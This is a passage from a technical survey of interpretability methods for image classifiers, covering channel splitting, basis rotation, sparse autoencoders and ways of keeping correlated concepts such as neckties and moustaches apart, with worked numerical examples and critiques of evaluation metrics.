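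Evidence that the new channels match concepts has to come from what they respond to. An unchanged output is not enough, because one could divide a channel's weights among several copies at random, and the copies would still add up to the original.

### Sorting images without rewiring

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) use the same idea without changing the network's connections. For each channel, they take the 100 images that activate it most and calculate the previous layer's contributions for each image. The k-means algorithm then sorts these lists of contributions into clusters, usually two. Each cluster is a "virtual" neuron, and a new image belongs to the closest cluster. In a ResNet-50, this separated a channel's responses to lipsticks from its responses to boars.

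To check the clusters, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that excited the channel and compared the crops using CLIP. Crops from the same cluster should have more similar CLIP embeddings than crops from different clusters. By this measure, clustering the contributions worked better than clustering the layer's own activations, and almost as well as clustering the crops by their DINOv2 embeddings, which served as an ideal reference.

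The activations do worse than the contributions because they describe everything in the picture. For example, one channel detects vegetation on the horizon. Two pictures of such vegetation can have very different activations if one also contains an airplane and the other a boat, even though neither object affects this channel. The contributions to the channel leave out anything that doesn't affect it.

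A virtual neuron is only a label for a group of images, so the network has no corresponding unit to delete, amplify or visualise. A picture containing both a lipstick and a boar would have to go into one cluster. K-means also returns as many clusters as the user specifies, even if the channel has only one meaning. Dreyer and colleagues use CLIP in place of human judgement throughout, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

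### Splitting without class labels

Bağcı and colleagues combine the two approaches. Like Dreyer and colleagues, they collect a channel's strongest activations and cluster the contributions that produced them. But they use single positions instead of whole images, so one image can provide examples of two concepts. Their clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense clusters, determines their number from the data and leaves ambiguous cases out.

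They then build a real channel for each cluster. If a connection clearly matters more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's channel gets all of the connection's weight. If several clusters clearly stand out, their channels share the weight equally, and if none does, all the new channels share it equally. In the toy example, the beak and wheel channels could each get half the weight of the "edge" connection. The beak channel's activation would then be 1.75 at the beak and 0.25 at the wheel, and the wheel channel's would be 0.25 at the beak and 2.75 at the wheel. The two channels add up to 2 at the beak and 3 at the wheel without a residual channel.

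This removes two of the most serious limits of the earlier method, the need for class labels and the restriction to two concepts. Bağcı and colleagues found the new channels about as coherent as those of the best competing methods, or more so, in several networks including DINOv2. A remaining limit is that the clusters come only from a channel's strongest activations, so they may miss a concept that activates the channel weakly, even if it appears in far more images.

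Users can also decide how to split a channel. In *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), users of PIP-Net sort the image patches that activate a mixed channel into two piles. The method then duplicates the channel and retrains only the resulting pair, one for each pile, along with their classifier weights. In a test on the CUB bird dataset with automatically chosen piles, splitting the ten most inconsistent channels raised purity, the share of a channel's top patches that contain its most common body part, from 0.84 to 0.90. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

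In a user study, 54 participants judged 80% to 88% of the split channels to be more consistent than before, depending on the dataset. They agreed with each other on 89% of the sorting decisions for birds, but on only 50% for cats and dogs. Michalski and colleagues suspect that the cat and dog channels held more than two concepts, which can't be sorted cleanly into two piles. Because the method retrains the copies, it doesn't preserve the network's output exactly. On a set of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

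### Splitting features that classes share

Mixed channels are also a problem in QPM, the classifier by Norrenbrock and colleagues that gives each class a few shared channels. On ImageNet, an average of about 100 classes share each channel. If a channel detects both gulls and sparrows, a picture of a gull also raises the scores of the sparrow classes that use it. *MonoQPM* (November 2026) splits such channels in a trained QPM and gives each class only the pieces that fit it.

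To find the pieces, the method takes the correctly classified training images of the channel's classes. For each image, it records the fraction of positions in each earlier channel where the activation is above zero after the ReLU. Two images that activate a channel for different reasons have probably also activated different channels in the earlier layers. Each image's list of fractions is long, so the method compresses it to a single number. Principal component analysis first keeps the directions along which the lists vary most. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the direction that best separates the classes, relative to the spread within each class.

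Along this direction, gulls might form one clump and sparrows another. The method fits one bell curve, then two, then three and so on, and chooses the number m with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

BIC(m) = (3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of images and L measures how well the curves fit. A better fit lowers the criterion, but each extra curve adds 3 ln n to it. With 500 images, an extra curve lowers the criterion only if it raises ln L by more than 9.3.

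Finally, the method assigns each class to every piece that accounts for enough of its images. The threshold is half an equal share, so with two pieces it is 25%. In one example, the gulls belonged only to one piece and the sparrows only to the other. Images of the parakeet auklet, a seabird, were split 66% to 34%, so it belonged to both.

When the model classifies a new image, it finds the highest-scoring class among those that use the channel. The pieces assigned to that class get the channel's activation, and the other pieces are set to a resting value. This leaves the model's top prediction unchanged, but the class scores determine which piece is active. If the model classifies a gull as a sparrow, the sparrow piece is active. The split improves the explanation of the model's prediction, but the pieces are not independent detectors of gulls and sparrows.

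### Prediction sets as a measure of interference

Because the top guess stays the same, accuracy can't show whether the split helped. *MonoQPM* instead uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The method measures how badly the true class fits the model's predictions on a separate set of calibration images, then sets a cutoff that enough of these images pass to reach the chosen coverage. The guarantee holds if the test images are of the same kind as the calibration images. A better model needs smaller sets for the same coverage.

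In the version most sensitive to interference, adaptive prediction sets, a class's score is the total probability of all the classes that are at least as likely as it is:

s(y) = Σ p(i), over all classes i with p(i) ≥ p(y)

Suppose that, for a picture of a gull, the model gives two gull species probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and five sparrow species 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The running totals are 0.50, 0.80, 0.86, 0.91, 0.95, 0.98 and 1. If the set keeps classes whose running total is at most 0.96, it contains both gulls and three sparrows. If splitting the channel reduces the sparrows' total probability from 0.20 to 0.05, the running totals start with 0.59, 0.95 and 0.965, so only the gulls remain. In practice the cutoff would change too, but false evidence spread over many unlikely classes still makes the sets larger.

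Anything that makes a model more confident can have a similar effect, even if it removes no interference. For instance, dividing all the class scores by a constant can shrink adaptive prediction sets. But on the CUB bird dataset, this rescaling worsened another kind of conformal prediction, which scores each class using only that class's probability. MonoQPM improved both kinds, so it did more than rescale the class scores.

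On ImageNet, MonoQPM reached 88% coverage with sets 66% as large as QPM's. The table shows fuzziness, a broader measure that averages the number of wrong classes in the set across all levels of coverage. All models are based on ResNet-50. The simple baseline "Similar classes" splits channels by grouping classes with similar weights in the original network, until there are twice as many pieces as channels.

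| Dataset | Ordinary network | QPM | QPM split by similar classes | MonoQPM | Pieces per channel in MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 2.05 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.58 |
| Stanford Cars | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 2.38 |
| Birds and cars together | 3.05 | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.69 | 2.64 |
| ImageNet | 5.49 | 20.46 | 17.03 | 16.45 | 4.93 |

MonoQPM beats QPM on every dataset, which is good evidence that the shared channels were causing interference. But the simple baseline does nearly as well, and better on cars, without using any activations. Grouping similar classes is enough to produce smaller sets, so smaller sets don't show that each piece is a concept. On ImageNet, MonoQPM closes only about a quarter of the gap between QPM and the ordinary network. Some of the remaining gap may come from giving each class so few channels.

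The number of pieces is also uncertain. On birds and cars together, other rules for choosing this number gave between 2.0 and 3.7 pieces per channel, and the fuzziness barely changed. Prediction sets can show that a channel has more than one meaning, but not how many.

The mixed dataset is also a more direct test, because birds and cars should share almost no concepts except colour. Even so, QPM assigned many channels to both. After splitting, no piece contained both a bird class and a car class in any of the three convolutional networks tested. The baseline did not achieve this in any of them.

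This result is impressive, but the test is easier than it looks. The method compares activity across the whole image, including things the channel ignores, such as roads and branches. Pictures of birds and cars differ in so many ways that almost any difference could separate them. Splitting a channel that mixes two kinds of bird is harder, and the correct answer is unknown. *MonoQPM* describes a channel that could be responding either to the eyes of all its birds or to different features of two groups. The internal activity forms two clear clusters, but looking at the pictures doesn't settle which description is right.

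Like the method of Hesse and colleagues, MonoQPM needs class labels, which it uses to find the separating direction and to assign the pieces. It takes a few minutes on the bird dataset but almost 12 hours and 300 gigabytes of memory on ImageNet, though more efficient code could reduce both the time and the memory.

### Rotating a finished layer without labels

Splitting one channel at a time doesn't help much if a concept is spread thinly over hundreds of channels. An alternative is to choose a new basis for the whole layer. Concept whitening does this with labelled examples and further training. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) look for an interpretable rotation of a trained layer's feature space without labelled examples or further training of the network.

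They start from the observation that most concepts are absent from any given patch of an image. A patch of a red car is not sky, grass or a face. If each axis of a layer detected one concept, only a few axes would respond at each position. They therefore search for perpendicular axes with this property. Each axis w has a detector that gives a value y between 0 and 1:

y = σ((w · x − b) / M)

Here x is the activation vector at a position, b is a threshold and σ is the sigmoid function. M controls how gradually the detector switches from 0 to 1.

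The main loss is the entropy −Σ q log₂ q, where q is each detector's share of the total response at a position. If two detectors have values of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if they respond equally. But values of 0.09 and 0.01 also give 0.47 bits, even though neither detector has responded strongly. A second loss, −Σ q log₂ y, where y is the detector's value, penalises weak responses. It is 0.47 for values of 0.9 and 0.1, and 3.79 for 0.09 and 0.01. A third loss penalises detectors that hardly ever fire, because otherwise a few detectors could dominate at every position. The last loss favours a wide margin between positive and negative responses.

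Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the axes on the last spatial layers of ResNet-18, VGG-16, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. They labeled each axis with the concept it matched best, as in Network Dissection, then calculated the sum of the axes' IoU values and a second score that reflects how many different concepts the axes cover. The new axes had a higher total IoU than the original channels in all four networks. They also covered more concepts in ResNet-18, but in VGG-16 they covered about as many as the original channels. Without the loss for inactive detectors, the total IoU was well below that of the original channels.

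Bau and colleagues showed that a random rotation makes a layer less interpretable. This experiment suggests that a well-chosen rotation can make it more interpretable, so a layer's own channels are not its best axes. However, some of the improvement may come from better thresholds. Doumanoglou and colleagues learned the thresholds for their new axes but set each original channel's threshold so that the channel fired at only 0.5% of positions, which limits the IoU for common concepts.

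They also compared their axes with 660 concept directions learned from labels. The unsupervised axes had a higher total IoU, but the supervised directions covered far more concepts, because several unsupervised axes often had the same label. This repetition may reflect how the network represents concepts, since a concept may well occupy several directions. It also leaves fewer axes for other concepts, because a rotation of a layer with 512 channels has only 512 axes.

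Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that perpendicular axes are a poor fit for concepts that go together, such as "car" and "car door". They point out that the 660 supervised directions were nearly perpendicular on average, at 86 degrees in ResNet-18 and 88 degrees in VGG-16, but random directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. The closest pairs, which are more informative, were only 46 and 58 degrees apart.

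### Sparse autoencoders

No rotation can give every concept its own axis if the layer is in superposition. Sparse autoencoders get around this because their dictionaries can hold many more vectors than the layer has channels. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the standard form:

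z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂z + b₂
Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W₂ are the dictionary vectors, which researchers usually call features. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the strengths so that only a few features are active at once. The ReLU is important for reducing interference because, with a suitable negative value in b₁, the encoder can set the toy layer's false wheel reading at the beak to zero and still detect the real wheel.

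The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong, even with a perfect dictionary. The beak in the toy layer has a strength of 4.47. If the autoencoder outputs 4.47 and λ is 1, the reconstruction error is 0 and the loss is 4.47. If it outputs 3.97 instead, the reconstruction error is 0.25 but the loss falls to 4.22. Training therefore makes the strengths too low. An alternative is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

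Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as the layers had channels. Earlier researchers had found neurons in the network that detect curves at many angles, with gaps in between. Gorton tested the new features on artificial curves of different angles and sizes. Some closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing angles. The result is particularly convincing because the artificial curves show what each feature responds to, and the gaps were known in advance.

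The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions into one feature for each direction and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. In these, the mixed feature was weaker and the other two were stronger. This supports the split but also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these cases as examples, not as a systematic test.

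Gorton trained some of the autoencoders on only part of a layer to save computing time. Many layers in InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and each feature seemed likely to stay within one branch. A later experiment on whole layers showed that many features were spread over several branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the branch known for curve detectors had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so an autoencoder trained on one branch can miss part of a concept.

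Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers in the middle of the network. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels, with 32 features active at a time. In most of these layers, features for animals were concentrated in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. In one layer, features for colours were concentrated in a branch with 1 by 1 filters.

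These branches resemble the channel groups that other methods create on purpose, except that they formed during ordinary training. The separation is loose, since in one layer the features for animal parts had between 40% and 60% of their weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Bozoukov trained only on the ten strongest activation vectors in each image, so the results may not apply to patterns that activate the network more weakly.

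### The cost of approximation

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the layer's output, whereas a rewired channel reproduces it exactly. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov states how large the error was. Common, strong patterns contribute most to the average error, so the autoencoder could lose a rare concept completely and the average may still be small.

Olson and colleagues measured the effect on classification by training one simple classifier on a ResNet's summary of each image and another on the strengths z from an autoencoder. Accuracy on ImageNet was 80.1% with the original summary and 78.3% with the autoencoder's strengths. With DINOv2, however, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.8%. Because each classifier was trained on the features it received, these figures don't show how much a finished network's accuracy would fall if it were given a reconstruction without retraining.

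According to Bağcı and colleagues, existing methods that produce purer features tend to change the network's behaviour more. They also list ordinary sparse autoencoders as unstable, meaning that repeated training runs can produce different dictionaries. This instability weakens the claim that the features are simply the concepts the network learned, and that claim was a main reason for not changing how the network is trained.

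The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. Adding it back restores the network's original output exactly, but no feature describes what it contains. Someone who deletes the "wheel" feature to make the network ignore wheels therefore can't tell from the dictionary whether the layer still contains information about wheels.

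## Keeping similar concepts apart

Two concepts can be hard to separate because they look alike, such as two varieties of apple, or because they usually appear together, such as neckties and moustaches in photographs of celebrities. Networks tend to give both kinds of pair similar directions. Researchers disagree about how to handle this. Some make the directions perpendicular, some deliberately keep related concepts close, and some give related concepts a shared part of the layer.

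### A pair that whitening leaves close

In the two-channel layer from the whitening example, each channel has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If images of one concept still average (2, 1) but images of the other now average (2, 0), the cosine between these averages is 0.89. Whitening moves them to (1.58, −1.58) and (1.05, −3.16), measured along the two diagonals, and the cosine is still 0.89. Whitening separated the earlier pair because it stretches the layer across the main diagonal, and those concepts lay on opposite sides of that line. These two lie on the same side, so the stretching moves both the same way.

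If we scale both averages to length 1, we can compare different directions for reading the concepts. Each cell in the table gives the reading for the direction's own concept, then for the other concept.

| Reading directions | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept's own direction | 1, 0.89 | 1, 0.89 |
| Best perpendicular axes | 0.85, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.53 |
| Perpendicular axes, second aimed at its concept | 0.45, 0 | 1, 0.89 |
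| Each perpendicular to the other concept | 0.45, 0 | 0.45, 0 |
| Two of three perpendicular axes | 0.32, 0 | 0.32, 0 |

The best perpendicular axes are each 32 degrees from their concepts, and the false readings are more than half as strong as the true ones. In the third row, one reading is clean, but the other is as mixed as before. In the fourth row, both readings are clean, but the two directions have a cosine of −0.89, so they can't both be axes of a rotated layer.

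The separation in the last row requires a spare dimension. This third axis holds what the two concepts have in common and reads 0.95 for both, which leaves a small, clean reading of 0.32 on each concept's own axis. Perpendicular axes can therefore separate similar concepts if the layer has enough spare dimensions, but the signal is weaker. After whitening, activations vary equally in every direction, so noise can hide a reading of 0.32 much more easily than a reading of 1.

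### Reasons to separate concepts or keep them close

Researchers separate correlated concepts mainly so that they can study or change one of them alone. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gives the example of foot size and body height, which a model could store as a single number if they always rose together in its training data. Such a model could not describe a short person with large feet. The same paper proves that, for generative models, a representation that separates correlated factors never achieves the best possible fit to the data, so training favours a mixed one. Classifiers have a different objective, but the result makes it less surprising that ordinary training leaves correlated concepts entangled.

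Separation doesn't have to mean that the readings are statistically independent. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) proposes a weaker goal, which is that every combination of values should be possible, however rare:

possible combinations = (possible values of z₁) × (possible values of z₂) × …

Neckties and moustaches can occur in any combination, since some people have both, some have neither and some have only one. But every sparrow is a bird, and a bird's nape can't be both red and white if it has only one colour. A method should be able to represent every combination that exists, including the rare ones, but treating concepts as completely independent is inaccurate when some combinations are impossible.

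The best argument for keeping concepts close is that their interference can be helpful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words in a text and then reconstruct them. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reconstruction of word i is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

where f is 1 if a word is present and 0 if not, w is its direction, and the sum covers all other words. Suppose the squared length for "Christmas" is 0.6 and its dot product with "December" is 0.4. A text with both words gives 1, which is exactly right, so the overlap has supplied the missing 0.4. A text with only "December" gives a false 0.4, which a negative bias and the ReLU can remove.

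This arrangement seems to arise mostly when a network has too few dimensions to keep features separate. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than 6 dimensions reproduced the circle. Those with 6 to 10 dimensions arranged the features as opposite pairs, and one with 12 dimensions made them all perpendicular. With 10,000 real words, related words formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, the clear clusters returned in 800 dimensions, because the overlapping arrangement needs smaller weights.

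Training for convolutional networks also usually includes weight decay, so related visual concepts may stay close for the same reason. However, these experiments used only text and artificial data. Interference that helps reconstruction can also make a concept harder to interpret. If "December" contributes to the reading for "Christmas", the reading partly measures a related concept, just as a "horse" probe does when it responds to pasture.

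Tucker and Shah (2022), in *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, argue that the right arrangement depends on the concepts. A change to someone's recorded sex should not affect a loan decision, so those two concepts should have perpendicular subspaces. Moving an image's representation towards "dog" should make "pug" more likely, so the subspaces for general and specific animal types should be parallel. Their network measures the alignment of two subspaces, with m and n perpendicular axes of length 1, as

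a = (1/mn) Σ (cosine between an axis of one and an axis of the other)²

Training can reward or penalise this value. It is meant to range from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for parallel ones, but it reaches 1 only for lines. Two identical planes score 0.5, because each axis of one plane matches one axis of the other and is perpendicular to the second. The values are therefore comparable only between subspaces of the same dimension. The idea is sound, but someone has to decide in advance how each pair of concepts should be related.

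### Parents that activate their children's axes

HaST-CW, the hierarchical version of concept whitening by Dai and colleagues, takes these relations from a tree. In their collection of farm images, "apple" is the parent of varieties such as "Fuji" and "Melrose". These varieties are siblings, and concepts whose parents are siblings are cousins. As in ordinary concept whitening, each concept has an axis q, and all the axes are perpendicular. The rotation now has two goals:

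maximise Σᵢ [ mᵢ · qᵢ + (1/Nᵢ) Σ mᵢ · q_c ]

where mᵢ is the average whitened activation for images of concept i, and the inner sum runs over the axes q_c of its Nᵢ children. Images of apples should activate the "apple" axis and also, on average, the axes for Fuji and Melrose.

This is an odd way to represent a hierarchy, because the formula rewards images of apples in general for activating the "Fuji" axis, although many apples are not Fujis. It doesn't reward images of Fujis for activating the "apple" axis, which would make more sense because every Fuji is an apple. The published pseudocode also differs from the formula in that it updates a child concept's axis using the child's own images, which would leave out the link to the parent.

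The method also trains the activations themselves with two losses based on the distance d between images:

sibling loss = max(0, m_S − d(image, sibling))
cousin loss = max(0, d(image, sibling) − d(image, cousin) + m_C)

The margins m_S and m_C set how far apart the images should be. Suppose m_S is 2 and m_C is 1, and an image is 1.5 from a sibling and 2 from a cousin. Both losses are then 0.5. They fall to zero once the sibling is at least 2 away and the cousin is at least 1 further away than the sibling. This keeps siblings distinct but closer to each other than to cousins.

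The collection had 9,173 images in 21 classes. In a two-dimensional plot, ordinary concept whitening scattered the three apple varieties among the other fruit, while HaST-CW grouped them together, far from the weeds and fairly close to other fruit. In an early layer, the five images that most activated the "Melrose" axis under ordinary concept whitening all showed weeds, and HaST-CW's axes matched their concepts better. In a ResNet-50, accuracy was 69.5% with the distance losses and 69.3% without them, a much smaller difference than the variation between the five runs of each version.

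The plots are weak evidence because the losses directly train the plotted distances. Dai and colleagues don't report purity or test whether someone can change "Fuji" without affecting "Melrose". Perpendicular axes don't guarantee this, because the method also keeps the activations for the two varieties fairly close. If those activations are at the angle in the worked case, each variety will produce a substantial reading on the other's axis.

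### A block of axes for each general concept

To make use of the axes that concept whitening leaves unlabelled, Barton, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, reserve a block of axes for each general concept, such as "nape colour". Some axes in the block have labels, such as "red nape" and "white nape". The others are free axes, intended for varieties that nobody has labelled. The objective is

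maximise Σₖ mean(qₖ · ψ) + λ Σ_S mean( max over axes j in block S of qⱼ · ψ )

where ψ is an image's whitened activation and all axes are again perpendicular. The first sum covers images with a specific label and aligns them with the matching axis. The second covers images with only a general label, and each of these counts only towards the axis in its block that already responds most strongly. The weight λ sets the balance between the two sums.

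Suppose an image is labelled only "nape colour", and its readings are 0.2 on "red", 0.5 on "white" and 0.6 on the free axis. Training turns the free axis towards this image. If the reading on "white" were 0.7, training would instead turn the "white" axis towards the image and away from white napes. The result can therefore depend on where the axes start, although images with specific labels help hold the labelled axes in place.

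To test the free axes, Barton and colleagues provided labels for black, green, red and white napes in the CUB bird photographs. They added pictures of blue napes to the general "nape colour" set without a colour label. In the seventh layer of a ResNet-18, the eight images that most activated the free axis had similar colouring, which their conference poster describes as blue napes.

This shows that a free axis can align with an unlabelled concept. But blue was the only colour without a label, so it was the one obvious concept left for the axis to represent, and eight images don't show how often the axis failed to respond to a blue nape. Withholding several colours at once would be a harder test. Several of the top images for the green axis showed green leaves behind the bird, so not every labelled axis aligned with its intended concept.

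The main comparison used the larger bird set, with 36 specific concepts in nine blocks, one for each body region and one for general properties. Axis purity in the seventh layer averaged 0.82, compared with 0.67 for ordinary concept whitening. With 38 types of object from COCO, grouped into categories such as animals and food, the difference was much smaller and largely disappeared in the deeper layers. Barton and colleagues suggest that blocks help more with birds because neighbouring body parts are easy to confuse, while ordinary whitening already separates animals from food. Their method also used images with only general labels, which ordinary whitening did not, so the blocks may not explain the whole gain.

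In tests on eight layers of ResNet-18, classification accuracy usually fell by less than 2% and never by more than 5%. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 classified birds slightly more accurately when the module replaced the best-performing layer.

The blocks are less separate than the name suggests, because the objective rewards pictures of napes for activating a nape axis but doesn't penalise pictures of beaks for activating it. Sharing a block also doesn't solve the problem in the worked example, since "red nape" and "white nape" still have perpendicular axes. A spare axis in the block could hold what the two have in common, but the objective doesn't encourage this.

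### What masked AUC measures

Barton and colleagues also report a "masked" AUC, which restricts the test to one block. It measures how well the "red nape" axis ranks red napes above napes of other colours. The baseline AUC compares red napes with all other concepts, including beaks and tails. For the larger bird set, the baseline AUC was 0.616 and the masked AUC was 0.865. They take the increase as evidence that the layer has the intended structure.

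But masking also changes the comparison images, and this alone can raise the score. Suppose a red nape has a 90% chance of ranking above another nape but only a 55% chance of ranking above a beak or tail. If napes make up a tenth of the comparison images, the baseline AUC is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.55, or 0.585. The masked AUC is 0.90, although the layer is the same.

The large gap may even be evidence against the blocks. If both scores use the same axis readings, the average AUC against other body parts is probably below 0.616, because comparisons with siblings raise the baseline. Axes for nape colours would then respond to many things that are not napes, even though the blocks were meant to confine these concepts to the right region.

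The baseline is also hard to reconcile with the purity results, since both supposedly compare each concept with all the others in the same layer of the same kind of network.

| Concept set, ResNet-18 | Purity | Masked AUC | Baseline AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, small | 0.80 | 0.834 | 0.691 |
| Birds, large | 0.82 | 0.865 | 0.616 |
| COCO objects, small | 0.86 | 0.861 | 0.759 |
| COCO objects, large | 0.87 | 0.887 | 0.758 |

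In all four cases the purity is much closer to the masked score than to the baseline, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the purity calculation also compared concepts mainly within their own blocks. If ordinary whitening had to rank each concept against everything, the fair comparison on the larger bird set would be its 0.67 against 0.616, and the advantage of the blocks would disappear. The two results may instead come from different training runs or different ways of choosing comparison images. The improvement from 0.67 to 0.82 is therefore only tentative evidence that blocks help.

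### An axis for what siblings share

The last row of the worked case suggests another design, in which a parent has its own axis that all its children share. *Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) does this for the classes in a tree. An image of a sparrow should activate the "bird" and "sparrow" axes, and an image of a finch should activate "bird" and "finch". If each activation is 1, the cosine between the two images is 0.5, and the cosine between either one and an image of an airplane is 0. Similar classes are close because they share an axis, but the activation on the "sparrow" axis is still 0 for a finch.

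The training target divides the activation between levels of the tree, with more on the finer levels. In a tree with two levels, "bird" gets 38% and "sparrow" gets 62%. The shared "bird" activation makes sparrows more similar to finches than to airplanes, while the activation on the species axes keeps sparrows and finches distinct. A second loss pushes the activations on all other axes towards zero.

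The new classifier matched an ordinary one on CIFAR-100, at 77.8% accuracy, and raised accuracy on a collection of aircraft photographs from 79.6% to 81.8%. Its mistakes were also milder. Sani and Anand measured how many levels up the tree from the true class one must go to reach an ancestor it shares with each of the network's five best guesses. The average on CIFAR-100 fell from 2.25 levels to 1.09. Training on the tree should cause this drop, so the drop isn't independent evidence that each axis has a clear meaning.

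A shared axis is the most natural solution for "sparrow" and "finch", and the results suggest that any loss of accuracy is acceptable. But the method works on a summary near the end of the network, where each axis represents a whole class. Nobody has shown that it would separate "hooked beak" from "long beak" in the feature maps of an earlier layer. It also doesn't help with neckties and moustaches, which have no common parent category to explain why they appear together.

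### Making concept vectors perpendicular afterwards

For concepts that merely appear together, Erogullari and colleagues leave the network unchanged and adjust only the concept vectors. For one concept, the ordinary vector w minimises

L_fit = ‖Z − t wᵀ − b‖²

Each row of Z holds the activations for one image, and the matching entry of t is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The best w comes closest to reproducing the activations when it is added to or subtracted from a common starting point b. But because the fit ignores all other concepts, a vector for "necktie" can also include whatever else tends to appear with neckties.

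Their method fits all the vectors together and adds a penalty for overlap:

L = L_fit + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ contains the cosine of every pair if the vectors have length 1. Each pair appears twice, so a pair with a cosine of c adds 2c² to the penalty. The pair in the worked case adds 1.6. Users can also multiply the entries for selected pairs by β before squaring, so a β of 100 makes the penalty for those pairs 10,000 times as large.

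The number of concepts has to be well below the number of channels for the vectors to be perpendicular and still fit their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on the 40 labelled attributes of the CelebA faces and on computer-generated birds, where a given beak had a 70% chance of appearing with a particular tail. In both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular on average.

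Averaging can hide a pair of similar vectors, however. Each concept's orthogonality score is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its vector and the others. If two of 40 vectors have a cosine of 0.89 and every other pair is perpendicular, both concepts still score 0.98.

In most of these experiments, the AUC for detecting concepts rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. The setting α controls the trade-off between making the vectors perpendicular and detecting concepts well. With α between 0.0001 and 1, the vectors for CelebA were nearly perpendicular and detected their concepts slightly better than vectors trained without the penalty. With much larger values, the AUC fell sharply, because vectors can be perpendicular without pointing at any concept.

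The effect also varied between concepts, with "pale skin" gaining most and "young" losing most. A plausible reason for the loss is that people judge age partly from grey hair, baldness and a double chin, which are also labelled attributes. Making the "young" vector perpendicular to the vectors for these attributes removes some of the best evidence of age. Whether this is a fault depends on whether those signs are part of what "young" means or are only correlated with it.

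A drop in AUC is ambiguous for the same reason. If the test photographs contain the same correlations as the training photographs, a moustache detector that also responds to neckties scores higher. Removing its response to neckties then lowers the AUC, even if the vector now represents moustaches better. A fairer test would use photographs in which moustaches and neckties appear independently.

### Adding or removing one concept

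Perpendicular vectors have an exact advantage for editing. Let a and b be concept vectors of length 1 and x an activation vector. Removing concept a subtracts its reading along a, so the reading for b becomes

b · [x − (a · x)a] = b · x − (a · x)(a · b)

If a and b are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the reading for b doesn't change. In the worked case, removing one concept with a reading of 1 lowers the other concept's reading by 0.89.

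The two editing tests by Erogullari and colleagues fit this prediction. In the image generator, where the ordinary "necktie" vector also added moustaches and eyeglasses, the adjusted vector added a necktie and changed little else. In the blond-hair classifier, subtracting the adjusted "timestamp" vector gave good accuracy on both stamped and clean photographs, whereas subtracting the ordinary one had lowered accuracy on the clean photographs. The adjusted vector's heat map was also concentrated more on the stamp and less on the white box that often accompanied it.

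The timestamp test is the stronger of the two because it measures what the network does after the edit. However, it shows only that the edit preserved overall accuracy, not that the network's response to the white box stayed the same. The necktie test relies on a few example pictures, with no count of how often moustaches appeared, and the image generator is a different kind of model from the classifiers in the other experiments.

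Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, study concepts that need more than one direction to represent. They aim to remove a background such as grass without damaging the network's ability to recognise cows. A detector for grass may use the cow's horns, so removing everything it uses would also remove part of the cow's representation.

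One method trains a cow detector and a grass detector together and requires their directions to be perpendicular. It then removes the cow direction from the activations and repeats both steps until no information about cows remains. At that point, the grass direction it finds can't depend on cow features such as horns. Further rounds find more grass directions. On two image datasets and one text dataset, this method was better than earlier ones at removing only the unwanted concept.

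Holstege and colleagues point out that perpendicular directions don't make concepts independent. If most cows stand on grass, the cow and grass readings will rise and fall together even if their directions are perpendicular. Concept whitening also requires the readings to be uncorrelated, which is unnecessary for cows and grass.

The cow and grass directions in the network may also not be perpendicular. Holstege and colleagues reply that in a large space, each concept probably still has a part that is perpendicular to the other and informative enough. As in the last row of the worked case, though, that part may be weak.

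### An experiment that could settle it

The most informative test would change one concept and measure the effect on its relatives. The correct effect depends on how the concepts are related:

| Change | Concept to measure | Correct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add a necktie | Moustache | None |
| Add a sparrow | Bird | Rises |
| Turn a red nape white | Red nape | Disappears |
| Turn a red nape white | Nape | None |

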